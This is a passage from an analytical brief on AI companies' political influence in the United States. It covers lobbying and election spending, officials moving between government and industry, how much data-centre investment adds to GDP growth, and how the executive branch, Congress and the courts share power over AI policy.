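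Companies also lobby directly. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, while Meta spent more than $24 million. Election spending is larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

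This spending has had mixed results. Many AI companies and investors wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump gave them part of what they wanted by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal those laws. The companies also disagree about export controls. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China, while Anthropic argued for tighter controls, so either decision would please part of the industry.

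Several officials came from the industry they now help to oversee. David Sacks kept working for his venture capital firm while advising the White House on AI. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, came from the AI data company Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan, an AI policy adviser, came from Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as reserve officers. Officials also move into the industry. Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the government's AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at Joe Biden's National Security Council.

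These moves give companies access and expertise, but they are weak evidence of control. The former officials at Anthropic did not prevent the Pentagon from designating it a supply-chain risk. Their ties to the previous administration may even have hurt the company, although neither court decided the case on that basis. The decision to allow H200 sales to China, which Nvidia had argued for publicly and privately, is a better example of corporate influence.

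### How much growth comes from data centres

A government depends more on AI companies if their spending keeps the economy growing. In the best-known estimate, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised Barack Obama, calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of the US economy in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. As Chen's brief reports the estimate, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% without that investment.

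Furman's calculation compares all the investment with total growth without subtracting imported equipment, so it does not show that data centres caused nearly all the growth. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. If Amazon buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion, leaving American GDP unchanged. If it pays a Virginia contractor $300 million for a building, most of that adds to GDP.

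AI investment adds less to US growth when more of the equipment is imported. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said in early 2026 that it had added "basically zero" in 2025, largely because of imports. Furman also warned against reading too much into his own figure, arguing that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries might have made up about half of the lost growth.

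For the whole of 2025, the direct contribution was probably much smaller than 92% of growth, though it is hard to say how much smaller. Spending has since risen sharply, and the contribution from American construction and power plants may have risen too. If Hatzius is right, a pause in building would cost the United States fewer jobs than the spending totals suggest, and companies have less leverage than they appear to. Even so, politicians may act on the 92% figure. In November 2025 Trump credited AI investment with helping to make the US economy the "HOTTEST" in the world. A fall in AI share prices would also hurt many households directly, regardless of what happened to GDP.

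### Power in the executive branch

Trump and his officials have gained more power over AI than Congress or the states have, although both accounts treat the government as a single actor. Trump announced the H200 sales, and a Commerce Department rule put them into effect. He imposed the chip tariff by proclamation, used executive orders to speed up permits and promote AI exports, and agreed on the safety accord with six companies. His administration acquired the Intel stake through a contract. None of these steps needed a new vote in Congress. The most valuable measure that did need one is the 2025 tax law, which lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment at once.

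Congress made much of this possible by giving earlier presidents broad powers over exports, imports and emergencies. It intended them for wars, hostile foreign governments and shortages, but an administration can apply them to AI by declaring that AI affects national security. Judges are reluctant to question such a declaration.

Individual deals are harder to challenge than orders because companies rarely sue over deals they have agreed to. Klaassen notes that the grant conversion made the government Intel's largest shareholder, but it was a private investor who sued over it, and the suit was against Intel's directors. Nvidia has not contested the 25% tariff it pays. Anthropic did go to court over its supply-chain designation, because it had refused the Pentagon's terms.

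Courts have still imposed limits. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, an appeals court ended an order that kept a coal plant open, and a California judge blocked one of the two measures against Anthropic. But judges usually rule after the government has acted, so an order can achieve its purpose and end before a court decides whether it was legal. Anthropic waited more than five months for the California judge's final ruling on a designation from early March, while the Commerce Department's controls on Fable lasted only 18 days.

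Congress has relied more on hearings and subpoenas than on new laws, but it controls federal spending. This is why the administration financed the Intel stake from existing grants and could not easily buy a tenth of Nvidia. From January, Democratic majorities can refuse to fund new deals but will find it much harder to undo earlier ones.

Power over AI is also divided within the executive branch. Bessent criticised Nvidia's management while Trump was helping its chief executive return to his job, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model while the rest of the Pentagon was removing Claude. Trump can settle such disputes himself, which makes access to him very valuable to companies. Relying on that access is risky, because he can withdraw a favour as quickly as he grants it.

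Decisions made by executive order may not last, because a later president can revoke them. Shares and signed contracts are harder to undo. Executive control is stronger in some other countries. In the UAE, Sheikh Tahnoon can speak for the government, the developer G42 and the investor MGX. In China, leaders can use private instructions to change what companies may buy, and no independent court will review those instructions.
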